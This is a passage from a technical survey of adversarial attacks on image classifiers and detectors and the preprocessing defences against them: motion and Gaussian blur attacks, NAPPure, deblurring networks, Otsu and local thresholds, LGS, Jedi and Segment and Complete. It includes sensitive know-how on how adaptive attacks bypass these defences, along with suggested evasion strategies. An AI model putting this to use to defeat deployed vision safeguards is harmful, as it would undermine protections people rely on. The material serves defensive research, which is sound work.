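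A naturally soft picture, such as a photograph of fog, can cause the same error. Suppose the prior sets the expected power at some frequency to 100, but the scene has only 20 and the perturbation adds 5. Ignoring noise, the estimate of H² is 25/100, or 0.25, so the inverse filter doubles the amplitude at that frequency, including the perturbation's contribution.

For example, if the algorithm wrongly returns the horizontal quarter-half-quarter kernel, ten Richardson-Lucy steps amplify vertical stripes two pixels wide from ±8 to about ±15 levels. The same error would remove one-pixel stripes, which this kernel can't produce, so a wrong kernel isn't always harmful. But an attacker who plans for the cleaning step can choose stripes that it amplifies. The kernel estimate also depends on the image, so the attacker can try to manipulate both the estimate and the classifier.

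### Motion blur as an attack

Blind deconvolution fits the problem better when the attack is itself a blur. Guo and colleagues' 2020 motion-blur attack first uses a network to separate the main object from the background. It then shifts each along its own straight path, by up to 40% of the image size in each direction, and averages the shifted copies. At each of up to ten steps, the attack uses the gradient to adjust the two paths and the weights in the average. All pixels in the object share one set of up to 15 weights, and all pixels in the background share another. In a stronger but less natural-looking version, every pixel has its own set.

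The table shows how often several changes to an image fooled Inception v3, and how often the same images fooled the denoising defence of Liao and colleagues. None of the attacks was designed with that defence in mind.

| Change to the image | Inception v3 | Denoising defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ = 15 | 34.7% | 16.9% |
| Motion blur, shared weights | 65.6% | 31.0% |
| Motion blur, separate weights for each pixel | 89.2% | 63.1% |
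| MI-FGSM | 97.8% | 6.9% |

MI-FGSM adds an ordinary perturbation to the image, and the denoising defence stopped nearly all of its attacks. The defence was much less effective against the motion blurs, which fooled the undefended network less often than MI-FGSM did but the defended one more often. Some of each drop in attack success may come from transfer to a different network instead of denoising. Still, the reversal suggests that a denoiser trained on added patterns has little to remove from a blur.

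Guo and colleagues then tried DeblurGANv2, a network trained to sharpen blurred photographs. They compared their attack with a version that still chose the paths but gave every shifted copy equal weight, as ordinary motion blur does. The figures are success rates on Inception v3.

| Attack | No deblurring | DeblurGANv2 | DeblurGANv2 retrained on attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weights | 65.3% | 31.4% | 22.9% |
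| Equal weights | 36.4% | 15.2% | 26.4% |

Deblurring cut the success of both attacks by more than half, though DeblurGANv2 removed a smaller share of the tuned attack's success when the kernels were larger. Retraining the deblurring network on images from the tuned attack helped further against that attack but made the network worse at removing ordinary motion blur. Both attacks were oblivious, meaning they computed gradients without the deblurring network.

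These three kinds of motion blur pose different problems for a method that estimates a kernel. If the camera moves sideways in a straight line, one kernel describes most of the image. Guo and colleagues tested this case in a simulator by moving a virtual camera along a computed path in front of 70 cars. The pictures fooled Inception v3 85.3% of the time but other networks only 10% to 15%. If the object and background move separately, a single kernel can't describe both, and the defender also has to find the boundary between them. If every pixel has its own weights, there may be more unknown weights than recorded pixel values, so recovering them would require a very strong prior.

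Training the classifier on blurred images is an alternative. Adding 200,000 images produced by the attack to the training set reduced Inception-ResNet v2's error on a standard set of motion-blurred photographs from 73.0% to 53.2%.

### A Gaussian kernel as an attack

Zhao and Li (2020), in *Blurring Fools the Network*, used an even simpler attack that changes only the widths of a Gaussian kernel. Each colour channel has one width for each direction, so the attack adjusts six numbers. It starts at σ = 10 and follows the gradient of the loss until the network's prediction changes.

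On 250 ImageNet photographs from five classes, a 9×9 kernel produced error rates of 95.2% on ResNet50 and 96.1% on DenseNet121. With a 3×3 kernel, the rates were 47.6% and 44.1%. Tuning contributed very little. Zhao and Li report that 97% to 98% of the images were already misclassified after the first blur at σ = 10, before any adjustment. These figures are slightly above the final error rates, so they may be percentages of the successful attacks only. Starting from a smaller σ made the attack much weaker.

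The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that heavy blur harms classifiers, and Zhao and Li present it as a warning about preprocessing. The error rates are still surprisingly high. A Gaussian with σ = 10 has a true spread of only 2.5 pixels when it is cut to 9×9 pixels. Belousov and colleagues used a blur with a spread of 2.2 pixels, which lowered DINOv2's accuracy by about four points. Different networks and images may explain much of the difference, and Zhao and Li give no error rate for the unblurred photographs.

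Such a kernel has only six unknown numbers, so it should be easier to estimate than a motion path. Recovering the image is harder, because at σ = 10 the nine weights along each axis are almost equal. A plain average of nine pixels erases stripes that repeat every 9, 4.5, 3 or 2.25 pixels, so this kernel nearly erases them, and rounding to whole grey levels destroys most of what remains. Even a defender who knows the exact kernel would have to guess the lost detail from the rest of the picture.

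### NAPPure

A generative model can supply such guesses. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines blind deconvolution with a diffusion model trained on the kind of image the classifier receives. It looks for a likely image that would turn into the received one when blurred. Ordinary diffusion purification looks for a likely image near the received one, but a blurred image may be far from its sharp original when measured pixel by pixel, so images of several classes can be equally near.

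For a blur attack, it minimises

‖D(x + s·n) − x‖² + λ₁‖k − k₀‖² + λ₂‖y − k ∗ x‖²

The first term adds random noise n of size s to the current estimate x, removes it with the diffusion model's denoiser D, and measures how far the result is from x. This difference is small for images that are likely under the diffusion model. The second term keeps the kernel k near the single-point kernel k₀, and the third makes the blurred estimate match the received image y.

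The method starts with x = y and k = k₀. In each iteration, it draws new noise, adjusts x to reduce the first and third terms, and then adjusts k to reduce the second and third. After up to 500 iterations, the classifier receives x.

Nan and colleagues tested it on about 500 images each from GTSRB (traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker started from a plain average over 5×5 pixels, or 15×15 on ImageNet, and could change each weight by up to 0.025. The table gives robust accuracy.

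| Defence | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial training on blur attacks | 61.7% | 20.1% | – |
| DiffPure | 61.5% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| NAPPure | 86.9% | 66.4% | 21.5% |
| NAPPure, type of attack unknown | 76.2% | 60.5% | – |

The advantage over ordinary purification is large on traffic signs (GTSRB), modest on CIFAR-10 and too small to distinguish from chance on ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than a point on GTSRB, by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.7 points on ImageNet.

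Traffic signs come in only 43 types with standard shapes, so the diffusion model can fill in a missing edge fairly reliably, whereas ImageNet is far more varied. The ImageNet attack was also less constrained. Each weight in a plain 15×15 average is only 0.0044, so a change of 0.025 can reshape the kernel completely, and the stated limit would even allow negative weights. NAPPure ran for 100 iterations on ImageNet, compared with 500 on the smaller images.

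The plain average may cause much of the damage on its own. Its spread is 1.4 pixels on images 32 pixels wide, equivalent to 13 pixels on an image 299 pixels wide. Nan and colleagues give no accuracy for the untuned blur, so we can't tell from the table how much of the damage comes from the attack and how much from ordinary blurring.

NAPPure estimates the image and kernel jointly, an approach that Levin and colleagues found to favour no blur. Its starting point and second term also favour no blur. The GTSRB result suggests that a prior learned from very similar images can overcome this tendency, at least when the method stops at the right time. In a related test with patches instead of blur, robust accuracy rose from 72.3% after 200 iterations to 74.2% after 500, then fell to 60.7% after 1,000. Further optimisation lowered the loss but probably moved the estimate away from the true image.

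The defender also needs to know the general type of attack. The main version handles only blur, with kernels up to the size it is set up for. A second version handles added patterns, blur, patches and distortion together, but scores 10.7 points lower on GTSRB and 5.9 points lower on CIFAR-10.

It is unclear whether the attacks were adaptive. Nan and colleagues describe them as white-box attacks made for each defence, but the objective they give includes only the classifier and the blur, not the purification. They don't explain how an attacker would obtain a gradient through hundreds of iterations of NAPPure, each of which runs the denoiser.

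Another result in the NAPPure paper suggests that its attacks were weak. The paper reports 79.1% robust accuracy for DiffPure against ordinary additive attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. That is close to the 81.5% that Lee and Kim measured with a crude gradient and far above the 46.8% they measured with a better one, although the classifiers and diffusion models differ. NAPPure's own results are therefore probably loose upper bounds on its robustness.

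### Deblurring networks as targets

A deblurring network such as DeblurGANv2 is trained on pairs of blurred and sharp photographs to output the sharp image directly, without estimating a blur kernel. A single pass through the network replaces the alternating search, so it runs quickly. It can also handle blur that varies across the image, but nothing in the calculation forces the output to be a sharper version of the input.

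Gandikota and colleagues exploited this in 2022. They attacked the two networks from the previous section, which receive the blur kernel, and also DeblurGANv2 and MPRNet, which do not. An untargeted attack made the output as different as possible from the normal one. A targeted attack tried to make the network output a picture the attacker chose. The figures are PSNR in decibels for blurred photographs of faces, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

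| Network | Receives the kernel | No attack, compared with the true image | Untargeted, compared with the true image | Targeted, compared with the true image | Targeted, compared with the attacker's picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | no | 26.8 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 26.8 |
| DeblurGANv2 | no | 27.1 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| Wiener-based network | yes | 22.9 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 11.3 |
| Gradient-descent network | yes | 27.0 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 10.2 |

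Under the targeted attack, MPRNet reproduced the attacker's image as accurately as it normally restored the true image. In the published examples, a woman becomes a baby and an elephant becomes a tiger. The two networks that receive the blur kernel never changed the content this much.

For DeblurGANv2, the untargeted attack raised the typical error from about 11 grey levels to 133. A change of at most 4 levels in the input therefore moved the output by roughly 120 levels or more, amplifying it about thirty times. A Gaussian blur never amplifies a change, and the Wiener filter in the previous section amplified it at most five times.

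Gandikota and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the networks. Blind deblurring has more possible solutions, which makes its output less stable, and the two blind networks trained only on blurred images without noise, whereas the other two trained on images with added noise. The test used only five faces and five other photographs, each blurred with eight kernels, but the effect is large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

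The experiments did not put a classifier behind the deblurring networks, but the results are a serious problem for using such a network as a cleaning step. If the network outputs a clear picture of a tiger, even a perfectly robust classifier should label it "tiger". The attacker would need the deblurring network's weights and a picture of a tiger, but no knowledge of the classifier.

DeblurGANv2 is also the network that halved the success of Guo and colleagues' motion-blur attack. Installing it helps against attackers who ignore it, but gives an attacker who plans for it an easier target than the classifier alone. To change an undefended classifier's answer, an attacker needs a perturbation suited to that classifier, whereas one that makes DeblurGANv2 output a different picture would probably work against many classifiers.

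An attacker who supplies the cleaning software can build the attack into it and leave the input image unaltered. *Pasadena* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a denoising filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Over most of the image, the weights come from an ordinary denoising network. In regions that matter for recognition, the filter mixes in weights chosen to raise the classifier's loss, while a second term in the objective keeps them close to the denoising weights. The output is meant to look cleaner than the noisy original but cause the classifier to err.

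## Finding artefacts with thresholds

Blurring and deblurring usually change the whole image, including parts the attacker did not alter. With segmentation, a defender can treat some pixels differently from the rest. A segmentation mask records which region each pixel belongs to. The simplest way to make a mask is to compare a value for each pixel, such as its brightness, with a threshold.

### Fixed cut-offs and Otsu's method

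A fixed cut-off t puts every pixel brighter than t in one class and the rest in another. This takes almost no computation, but a cut-off that suits a well-lit photograph may put every pixel of a darker one in the dark class.

Otsu's method, which Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1979, computes t from the image. It tries every cut and chooses the one that makes each class as uniform as possible. Let w0 and w1 be the shares of pixels in the dark and bright classes, m0 and m1 their means, v0 and v1 their variances, and m the mean of the whole image. The total variance is then

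(w0·v0 + w1·v1) + w0·(m0 − m)² + w1·(m1 − m)²

The bracket at the start is the variance within the classes, and the other two terms are the variance between them. The total is the same for every cut, so minimising the variance within classes means maximising the variance between them. Because m = w0·m0 + w1·m1, the difference m0 − m equals w1·(m0 − m1), and m1 − m equals w0·(m1 − m0). Substituting these gives Otsu's criterion:

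w0·w1·(m0 − m1)²

The table applies it to eight pixels with the values 10, 11, 12, 13, 198, 200, 205 and 210.

| Cut between | w0·w1 | m0 | m1 | Between-class variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 | 0.234 | 11 | 165.2 | 5,573 |
| 13 and 198 | 0.25 | 11.5 | 203.25 | 9,192 |
| 198 and 200 | 0.234 | 48.8 | 205 | 5,718 |

The best cut gives 0.25 × 191.75², or about 9,190. The total variance is 9,203, so only about 11 remains within the classes.

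The factor w0·w1 makes Otsu's method poor at finding small objects. A patch of 42×42 pixels covers 2% of a 299×299 image. If the patch is 150 levels brighter than everything else, separating it scores 0.02 × 0.98 × 150², or 441. If sky and ground each fill half the image and differ by 50 levels, separating them scores 0.25 × 50², or 625, so the method would choose that split instead of isolating the patch.

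### Local thresholds

A single cut-off also fails when the lighting is uneven. Suppose a shadow falls across a printed page. In the shadow the ink has a value of 40 and the paper 100, while in the light the ink has 120 and the paper 220. The well-lit ink is brighter than the shaded paper, so no single cut-off separates ink from paper.

A local adaptive threshold compares each pixel with the mean of the window around it, minus a constant C. If ink covers a sixth of each window, the local means are 90 in the shadow and about 203 in the light. With C = 10, the thresholds are 80 and 193, and each correctly separates ink from paper in its own region.

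The constant C matters most on blank areas. On a plain wall, every pixel equals its local mean, so with C = 0 a change of one level can decide a pixel's class. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 levels, C has to be about 16, because the attacker can lower one pixel by 8 and raise all its neighbours by 8.

### Connected components and small specks

A mask often contains stray pixels. To remove them, software first groups the marked pixels into connected components. It starts at any marked pixel, adds its marked neighbours, then their marked neighbours, and so on until the group stops growing. It then starts again at a marked pixel outside the group. In the mask below, 1 means marked.

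0 1 0 0 0 0

0 0 0 1 1 0

0 0 0 1 1 0

1 0 0 1 0 0

There are three components, with areas of one, one and five pixels. A minimum area of three removes the two single pixels and keeps the large component.

Erosion and dilation do a similar job without counting pixels. Erosion keeps a marked pixel only if all its neighbours are marked, and dilation marks every neighbour of a marked pixel. Erosion followed by dilation removes specks, while the reverse order fills small holes. An attacker who knows the minimum area can split a patch into pieces smaller than that, although this may weaken the patch.

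### A perturbation spread over the whole image

Changing each of the eight pixels by up to 8 levels leaves every pixel in the same class. The dark pixels can't rise above 21 and the bright ones can't fall below 190, so Otsu's threshold still falls between them. The attack therefore doesn't change the mask, so the mask can't be used to detect the perturbation.

A local threshold with a small C can make a faint pattern visible on a smooth surface, but it also makes camera noise and paper grain visible.

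The defender could instead replace every pixel with a value for its class. If the values are 0 and 255, the clean and attacked rows become identical. Class means would work less well, because if the attacker raises all four dark pixels by 8 levels, their mean rises from 11.5 to 19.5 and the change survives.

Replacing pixels also removes every difference within a class, such as the one between 198 and 210. This hardly matters for handwritten digits, which are almost black and white already. In photographs, shading and texture carry much of the information, and many pixels lie close to any cut-off. With t = 128, raising a pixel from 125 to 133 turns it from black to white, so a change of 8 levels becomes one of 255. If a photograph used all 256 levels equally, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels could push pixels at 16 of those levels across the cut-off, which is 6% of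 the pixels, or about 5,600 in a 299×299 image.

### Handwritten digits

*Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (Graese, Rozsa and Boult, 2016) tested Otsu's method on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Thresholding raised the network's accuracy on 10,000 FGSM images from 0% to 99.24% and lowered its accuracy on clean images only from 98.96% to 98.76%. A slight blur recovered 58.6% of the attacked images.

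The attack was oblivious to the defence, and it raised ε for each image only until the model's answer changed, so the images were easy to recover. But thresholding can also resist an adaptive attack here. If every pixel were exactly 0 or 1 and the cut-off were fixed at 0.5, no change smaller than 0.5 could alter the thresholded image. MNIST digits come close to this, but they have some grey pixels that an attacker could still flip.

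Thresholding is such a strong filter that it can remove changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows pairs of images that people label as different digits but that become identical after thresholding. A grey stroke just below the cut-off might make a 3 look like an 8 to a person, but the model would still receive a 3.

Graese and colleagues concluded that, for text, adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". Their experiment supports a narrower claim about small perturbations of nearly black-and-white images. They also suggested despeckling to remove noise that thresholding would leave behind, but did not test it.

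### More colours for photographs

Photographs need more than two classes. The k-means algorithm chooses k representative colours, then repeatedly assigns each pixel to the nearest colour and moves each colour to the mean of its pixels. With two classes of grey, it has the same aim as Otsu's method. Jalalpour, Wang and colleagues combined k-means with a Gaussian blur in *Leveraging Image Processing Techniques to Thwart Adversarial Attacks in Image Classification* (2020).

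In the oblivious tests by Wang and colleagues, this combination with 128 colours reached 87.0% on Inception v3 under iterative FGSM, about ten points more than the blur alone. Under DeepFool, it scored about three points higher than the blur alone on Inception v3 (91.5%) but 3.5 points lower on ResNet50 (85.2%).

These results provide little evidence about adaptive attacks. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) notes that simple BPDA attacks broke several earlier cleaning steps, including reducing colour depth. It also cites work that considered a fixed set of colours unsuitable for ImageNet, where colours are not well separated.

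### Edge-guided smoothing

Wang and colleagues also used thresholds to decide how strongly to blur each region. They first apply the Canny edge detector, which measures how steeply brightness changes at each pixel and compares the result with two thresholds. Pixels above the upper threshold count as edges, and those between the two count only if they connect to an edge pixel above the upper one. With thresholds of 40 and 100, a pixel of strength 60 is an edge only if it belongs to a line that exceeds 100 somewhere.

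The software sets both thresholds for each image by estimating how many edges of a given strength would appear by chance in pure noise. It then uses the edge map to choose each region's kernel size, with larger kernels where there are few edges. One parameter controls how strong an edge must be to count, and another controls where the method switches between kernel sizes.

| Cleaning step | Inception v3, DeepFool | Inception v3, iterative FGSM | ResNet50, DeepFool | ResNet50, iterative FGSM |
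|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian blur | 88.3% | 76.5% | 88.7% | 77.2% |
| Edge-guided, more edges | 92.0% | 70.5% | 90.9% | 69.8% |
| Edge-guided, fewer edges | 90.4% | 81.9% | 87.8% | 78.7% |

The setting with fewer edges beats plain blur against both attacks on Inception v3, but neither setting beats it against both on ResNet50. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect must choose one setting, so the benefit is less certain than it appears from the best figure for each attack.

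Wang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker could try to add faint edges to smooth surfaces so that the method switches to a smaller kernel where a large one would have removed the perturbation.

### Gradient thresholds for patches

Brightness is a poor way to find a patch, but patches often have other unusual properties. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, observed that brightness tends to change sharply from pixel to pixel inside a patch. Their method, LGS, measures the image gradient, which is the rate of this change and has nothing to do with the gradient of a model's loss:

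‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

Here a and b are the two directions in the image. LGS rescales the result so that the flattest point in the image has g = 0 and the steepest has g = 1. It divides the map into overlapping blocks of 15×15 pixels and sets g to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less. Each pixel then becomes

x · (1 − λg)

with λg limited to the range from 0 to 1. Despite the name, this formula darkens pixels instead of averaging them. With λ = 2.3, a pixel of 200 in a flagged block falls to 62 if g = 0.3, and any pixel with g above 0.43 turns black.

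Naseer and colleagues tested LGS with Inception v3 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attack optimised a separate patch for each image and placed it near the border, where it was unlikely to cover the main object. It did not take LGS into account. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Cleaning step | No patch | 42×42 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
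| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.7% | 67.7% | 55.7% |
| Saliency masking | 52.8% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| Median filter, 3×3 | 70.6% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Gaussian blur, window of 5 | 61.8% | 59.5% | 55.3% |

Saliency masking looks for the region that most influences the model's answer and alters it. LGS did better with and without a patch.

Naseer and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, using BPDA with the identity function as the substitute gradient. It succeeded on 18% of images with LGS, compared with 88% without a defence. But the identity is a bad approximation of a step that turns much of the patch black. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) instead computed the gradient through the darkening formula itself and obtained very different results, measured as accuracy on ImageNet.

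| Defence | Attack | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | oblivious | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | adaptive | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Saliency masking | oblivious | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Saliency masking | adaptive | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The attacker could place patches only in the corners, so a less restricted attack might have lowered accuracy further. The thresholds have no useful gradient, but the darkening formula gave the attacker enough information.

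If the steepest edge in an image is 255 levels per pixel and the flattest area has no gradient, a block needs an average gradient above 25.5 levels per pixel to exceed the threshold. A smoother patch that changes by 20 levels per pixel stays below it, yet can go from black to white and back about every 26 pixels.

### Entropy thresholds for patches

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, used entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a window are:

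H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A window of one grey level has an entropy of 0 bits, one split equally between two levels has 1 bit, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has 8 bits. Patches had an average entropy at least about 30% higher than natural images. When an attack started from a plain patch, the entropy rose almost to that of random noise as the optimisation progressed.

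Jedi slides a window across the image and marks places where the entropy exceeds

μ + (w₁ + w₂) · σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in clean images (this σ is unrelated to blur). The defender sets w₁ according to how many false alarms are acceptable, and w₂ depends on the image being checked. If μ = 5 bits, σ = 0.8 bits and the weights sum to 1, the threshold is 5.8 bits.

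Jedi removes scattered clusters of marks because naturally busy areas are mostly edges, which produce such clusters. A small trained network then completes the shape of the patch, and inpainting fills in the patch area.

| Images | Measure | No patch | Patch | Patch, with Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | accuracy | 74.1% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Pascal VOC | accuracy | 72.2% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
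| CASIA, indoors | average precision | 91.5% | 39.6% | 88.2% |
| INRIA, outdoors | average precision | 53.2% | 12.2% | 28.0% |

Average precision measures how well a detector finds people without reporting people who aren't there. The attacks were oblivious, meaning they were made without knowledge of the defence. Jedi does worst on INRIA, where busy outdoor backgrounds also have high entropy. In a separate test on INRIA with natural-looking patches, Jedi located 38.8% of the patches, compared with 73.1% for LGS. A patch counted as located if its overlap with the mask was more than half of their combined area.

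The same weakness may explain the results of a later comparison. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested patches that hide people from 11 detectors. Average precision for people was 30.7% without a defence, 58.9% with Jedi and 71.6% with LGS. Tarchoun and colleagues, by contrast, had found Jedi better than LGS at restoring correct answers. The 2025 figures are averages, and the lowest scores were 19.0% for Jedi and 29.6% for LGS.

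Entropy and gradient thresholds can give opposite results because entropy depends only on how often each pixel value occurs, not on how the pixels are arranged. A black-and-white checkerboard has very steep gradients but an entropy of only 1 bit. A smooth ramp that rises by one level per pixel across a 50×50 window has almost no gradient but an entropy of 5.6 bits, because it uses 50 levels equally.

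Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) combined the two observations by looking for regions with many edges and details. They report an overlap of more than 88% with real patches on selected images.

### Attackers who lower the entropy

Tarchoun and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that limits the patch's entropy. At regular intervals, the attack tries replacing one colour at a time with the most similar remaining colour, then keeps the replacement that weakens it least. The resulting patches partly evaded Jedi, but their success rate against an undefended model fell from 64% to 8%. Tarchoun and colleagues concluded that effective patches may inherently need high entropy.

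The LGS experiments give some reason to doubt this. Naseer and colleagues also tried rounding each colour channel to 2 bits, which leaves at most 64 colours and so at most 6 bits of entropy. The 42×42 patches still lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 16.3%. With 1 bit per channel, or at most 3 bits of entropy, they lowered it from 39.9% to 25.9%. The patches were not designed for either kind of rounding, so one designed with few colours might work better. However, each patch was made for a single image, whereas Tarchoun and colleagues wanted one patch that worked on many, which is harder.

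*IAP* (2025) makes patches that are barely visible. They got past six patch defences, including Jedi, with high success rates. A faint patch keeps most of the texture beneath it, so it probably changes the local entropy very little.

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing patch defences, but defences based on properties common to all patches are relatively robust. Jedi is one of these only if every effective patch needs high entropy.

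### Filling the removed region

Once a mask M marks the suspected patch, the defender can replace the region with new content c:

(1 − M) · x′ + M · c

If the mask M covers the whole patch and the fill value c doesn't depend on the patch, none of the attacker's pixel values reach the model. A blur can't do this because it keeps a weighted average of the patch's pixels.

Suppose a patch covers the three middle pixels of a row whose visible pixels are 100, 110, 150 and 160, and the image mean is 118.

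| Filling | Resulting row |
|---|---|
| Black | 100, 110, 0, 0, 0, 150, 160 |
| Image mean | 100, 110, 118, 118, 118, 150, 160 |
| Simple inpainting | 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150, 160 |

Blanking the region out is simplest, but it creates strong edges that the model may mistake for part of an object. Filling it with the mean pixel value usually creates weaker edges. Inpainting extends the surroundings into the gap. Jedi's version works inwards from the border and replaces each missing pixel with a weighted sum of nearby known pixels. The weights follow the direction of local structures.

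Inpainting needs a mask that covers the whole patch. If the mask misses part of the edge, the software treats that part as background and spreads its colours into the gap. Dilating the mask by a few pixels reduces this risk but removes more of the scene. No filling method can recover an object that the patch covered completely.

The defender can also refuse to classify the image. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version of Jedi that runs the model before and after inpainting and reports an attack if the two outputs differ.

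### What false alarms cost

A false alarm removes part of an unattacked image. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) notes that methods which smooth or clip gradients often remove useful evidence for the correct class. The damage depends on which part is removed, so removing a bird's head may change the model's answer, while removing a piece of sky rarely does.

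In the LGS tests, saliency masking gave higher accuracy on images with a 42×42 patch (67.7%) than on images without one (52.8%). Without a patch, the most influential region is usually the object itself, so the defence damages what the model has to recognise.

Saliency masking raises average accuracy only if more than about 29% of images carry a 42×42 patch, according to the break-even formula from the blur tests. For LGS with λ = 2.3, the figure is about 7%. Both calculations assume the attacker does not know about the defence.

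Tarchoun and colleagues report that, on ImageNet, 2.8% of the predictions that had stayed correct despite a patch became wrong after Jedi cleaned the images. All these images contained a patch, so the figure doesn't quite measure how much accuracy Jedi loses on clean images.

An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately, for example by covering a traffic sign with a high-entropy pattern that wouldn't by itself cause the model to misclassify it. If the defence marks the sign as a patch and paints over it, the model can't recognise the sign.

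## Finding artefacts with segmentation networks

A threshold depends on a property chosen in advance, such as steepness or entropy, and an attacker can design a patch that lacks it. A segmentation network instead learns from examples which pixels belong to a patch. It can combine colour, texture, shape and surroundings, but an attacker can also compute gradients through it and search for images that it masks incorrectly.

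### From an image to a mask

Many segmentation networks follow the U-Net design, which Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox introduced for medical images in 2015. A U-Net has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder applies layers of learned filters and repeatedly halves the width and height of the image. After four halvings, an image 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 32 positions wide. Each position holds a long list of numbers with a lot of information about what a broad area of the image contains, but little about where the edges in it are.

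The decoder repeatedly doubles the width and height until its output is as large as the original image. At each size, a skip connection copies the encoder's output of that size directly to the decoder, which combines the sharp edges in the copy with the coarse description. Without skip connections, the decoder would have to estimate each boundary from grid positions 16 pixels apart.

The last layer gives each pixel i a probability qᵢ of belonging to a patch. Training compares these probabilities with the true mask M, which is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

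−Σ [Mᵢ · log qᵢ + (1 − Mᵢ) · log(1 − qᵢ)]

Only one of the two terms in the loss is nonzero at each pixel. A patch pixel with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61. After training, the software marks every pixel with a probability above 0.5.

The share of correctly labelled pixels is a poor measure of such a mask's quality. A 100×100-pixel patch fills 4% of a 500×500 image, so a network that marks nothing labels 96% of pixels correctly. Researchers usually report the overlap instead, which is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true mask divided by the number in at least one of them, so a network that marks nothing scores zero.

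### Promptable models and training data

A promptable segmentation model outlines whatever the user points at. The best-known example is Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on more than a billion masks. The user supplies a point, a box or a rough mask. A large encoder processes the image once, and a small decoder combines the result with the prompt, so trying another prompt takes little extra computation. A point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the whole person, so the model can return several masks.

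A promptable segmentation model has learned to find the boundaries of objects but not to recognise which objects are harmful, so it will outline a sticker as readily as the traffic sign beneath it. To use it against adversarial patches, a defender needs another method to choose among the masks or to supply the prompt, such as a box around a region with unusually high entropy.

A network that marks what to remove must be trained on images containing patches, each with an exact mask. When a patch is added digitally, the software that inserts it can also generate the mask. Printed patches in photographs have to be outlined by hand. For *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), three annotators outlined the patches in APRICOT, a collection of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. The training set also needs images without patches, or the network may learn to mark something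 in every picture.

The variety of training patches matters as much as their number. *IPG* (2025) warns that models trained on patches with particular shapes and positions may withstand only those patches.

### Segment and Complete

Liu and colleagues' method, SAC, finds a patch, extends the mask to a full square and blacks out the square before an object detector receives the image. The detector needs no retraining.

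1. The defender attacks the detector to produce 55,000 images with 100×100-pixel patches, and trains a U-Net to mark the patches. During training, the software randomly swaps 30% of these images for their clean originals.
2. The defender then attacks the U-Net itself. PGD looks for patch contents that raise the cross-entropy loss, meaning that the network misses the patch or marks the wrong pixels, and training adjusts the network to mark these patches correctly. This step needs neither the detector nor any manual labels.
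3. For a new image, the U-Net produces a first mask, which may have holes or missing edges.
4. Shape completion compares this mask with every possible square of the expected sizes. It keeps each square that differs from the mask in at most a share γ of the square's area, and marks all the pixels in all the squares it keeps.
5. The software sets the marked pixels to black and passes the image to the detector.

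Suppose the patch is a 4×4 square and the network misses its right-hand column, so the first mask has 12 pixels. This mask differs from the true square by 4 pixels, or 25% of the square's area, and differs by the same amount from the square one column to the left. With γ = 0.25, the method keeps both squares and marks the 20 pixels they cover, 16 in the patch and 4 in the background.

If the first mask is within γ of the true patch, the true square is among those kept, so the final mask always covers the patch. The guarantee does not apply when the network's error is larger than γ. A large γ tolerates more errors but marks more of the scene, so SAC starts at 0.1 and raises γ only while no square qualifies.

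An attacker might exploit this search by making the network detect only a 50×50 corner of a 100×100 patch. A 50×50 square would then fit the first mask perfectly, so the search would stop at γ = 0.1 and leave most of the patch in place.

### Results under both kinds of attack

Liu and colleagues tested SAC on 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, each with one patch at a random position. The attacker could choose any pixel values inside the patch and computed a new patch for every image. The table gives results for 100×100 patches as mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over object classes.

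| Defence | No patch | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Adversarial training of the detector | 40.2% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 45.6% | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing, window of 3 | 46.0% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| LGS | 42.7% | 35.2% | 15.9% |
| SAC | 49.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |

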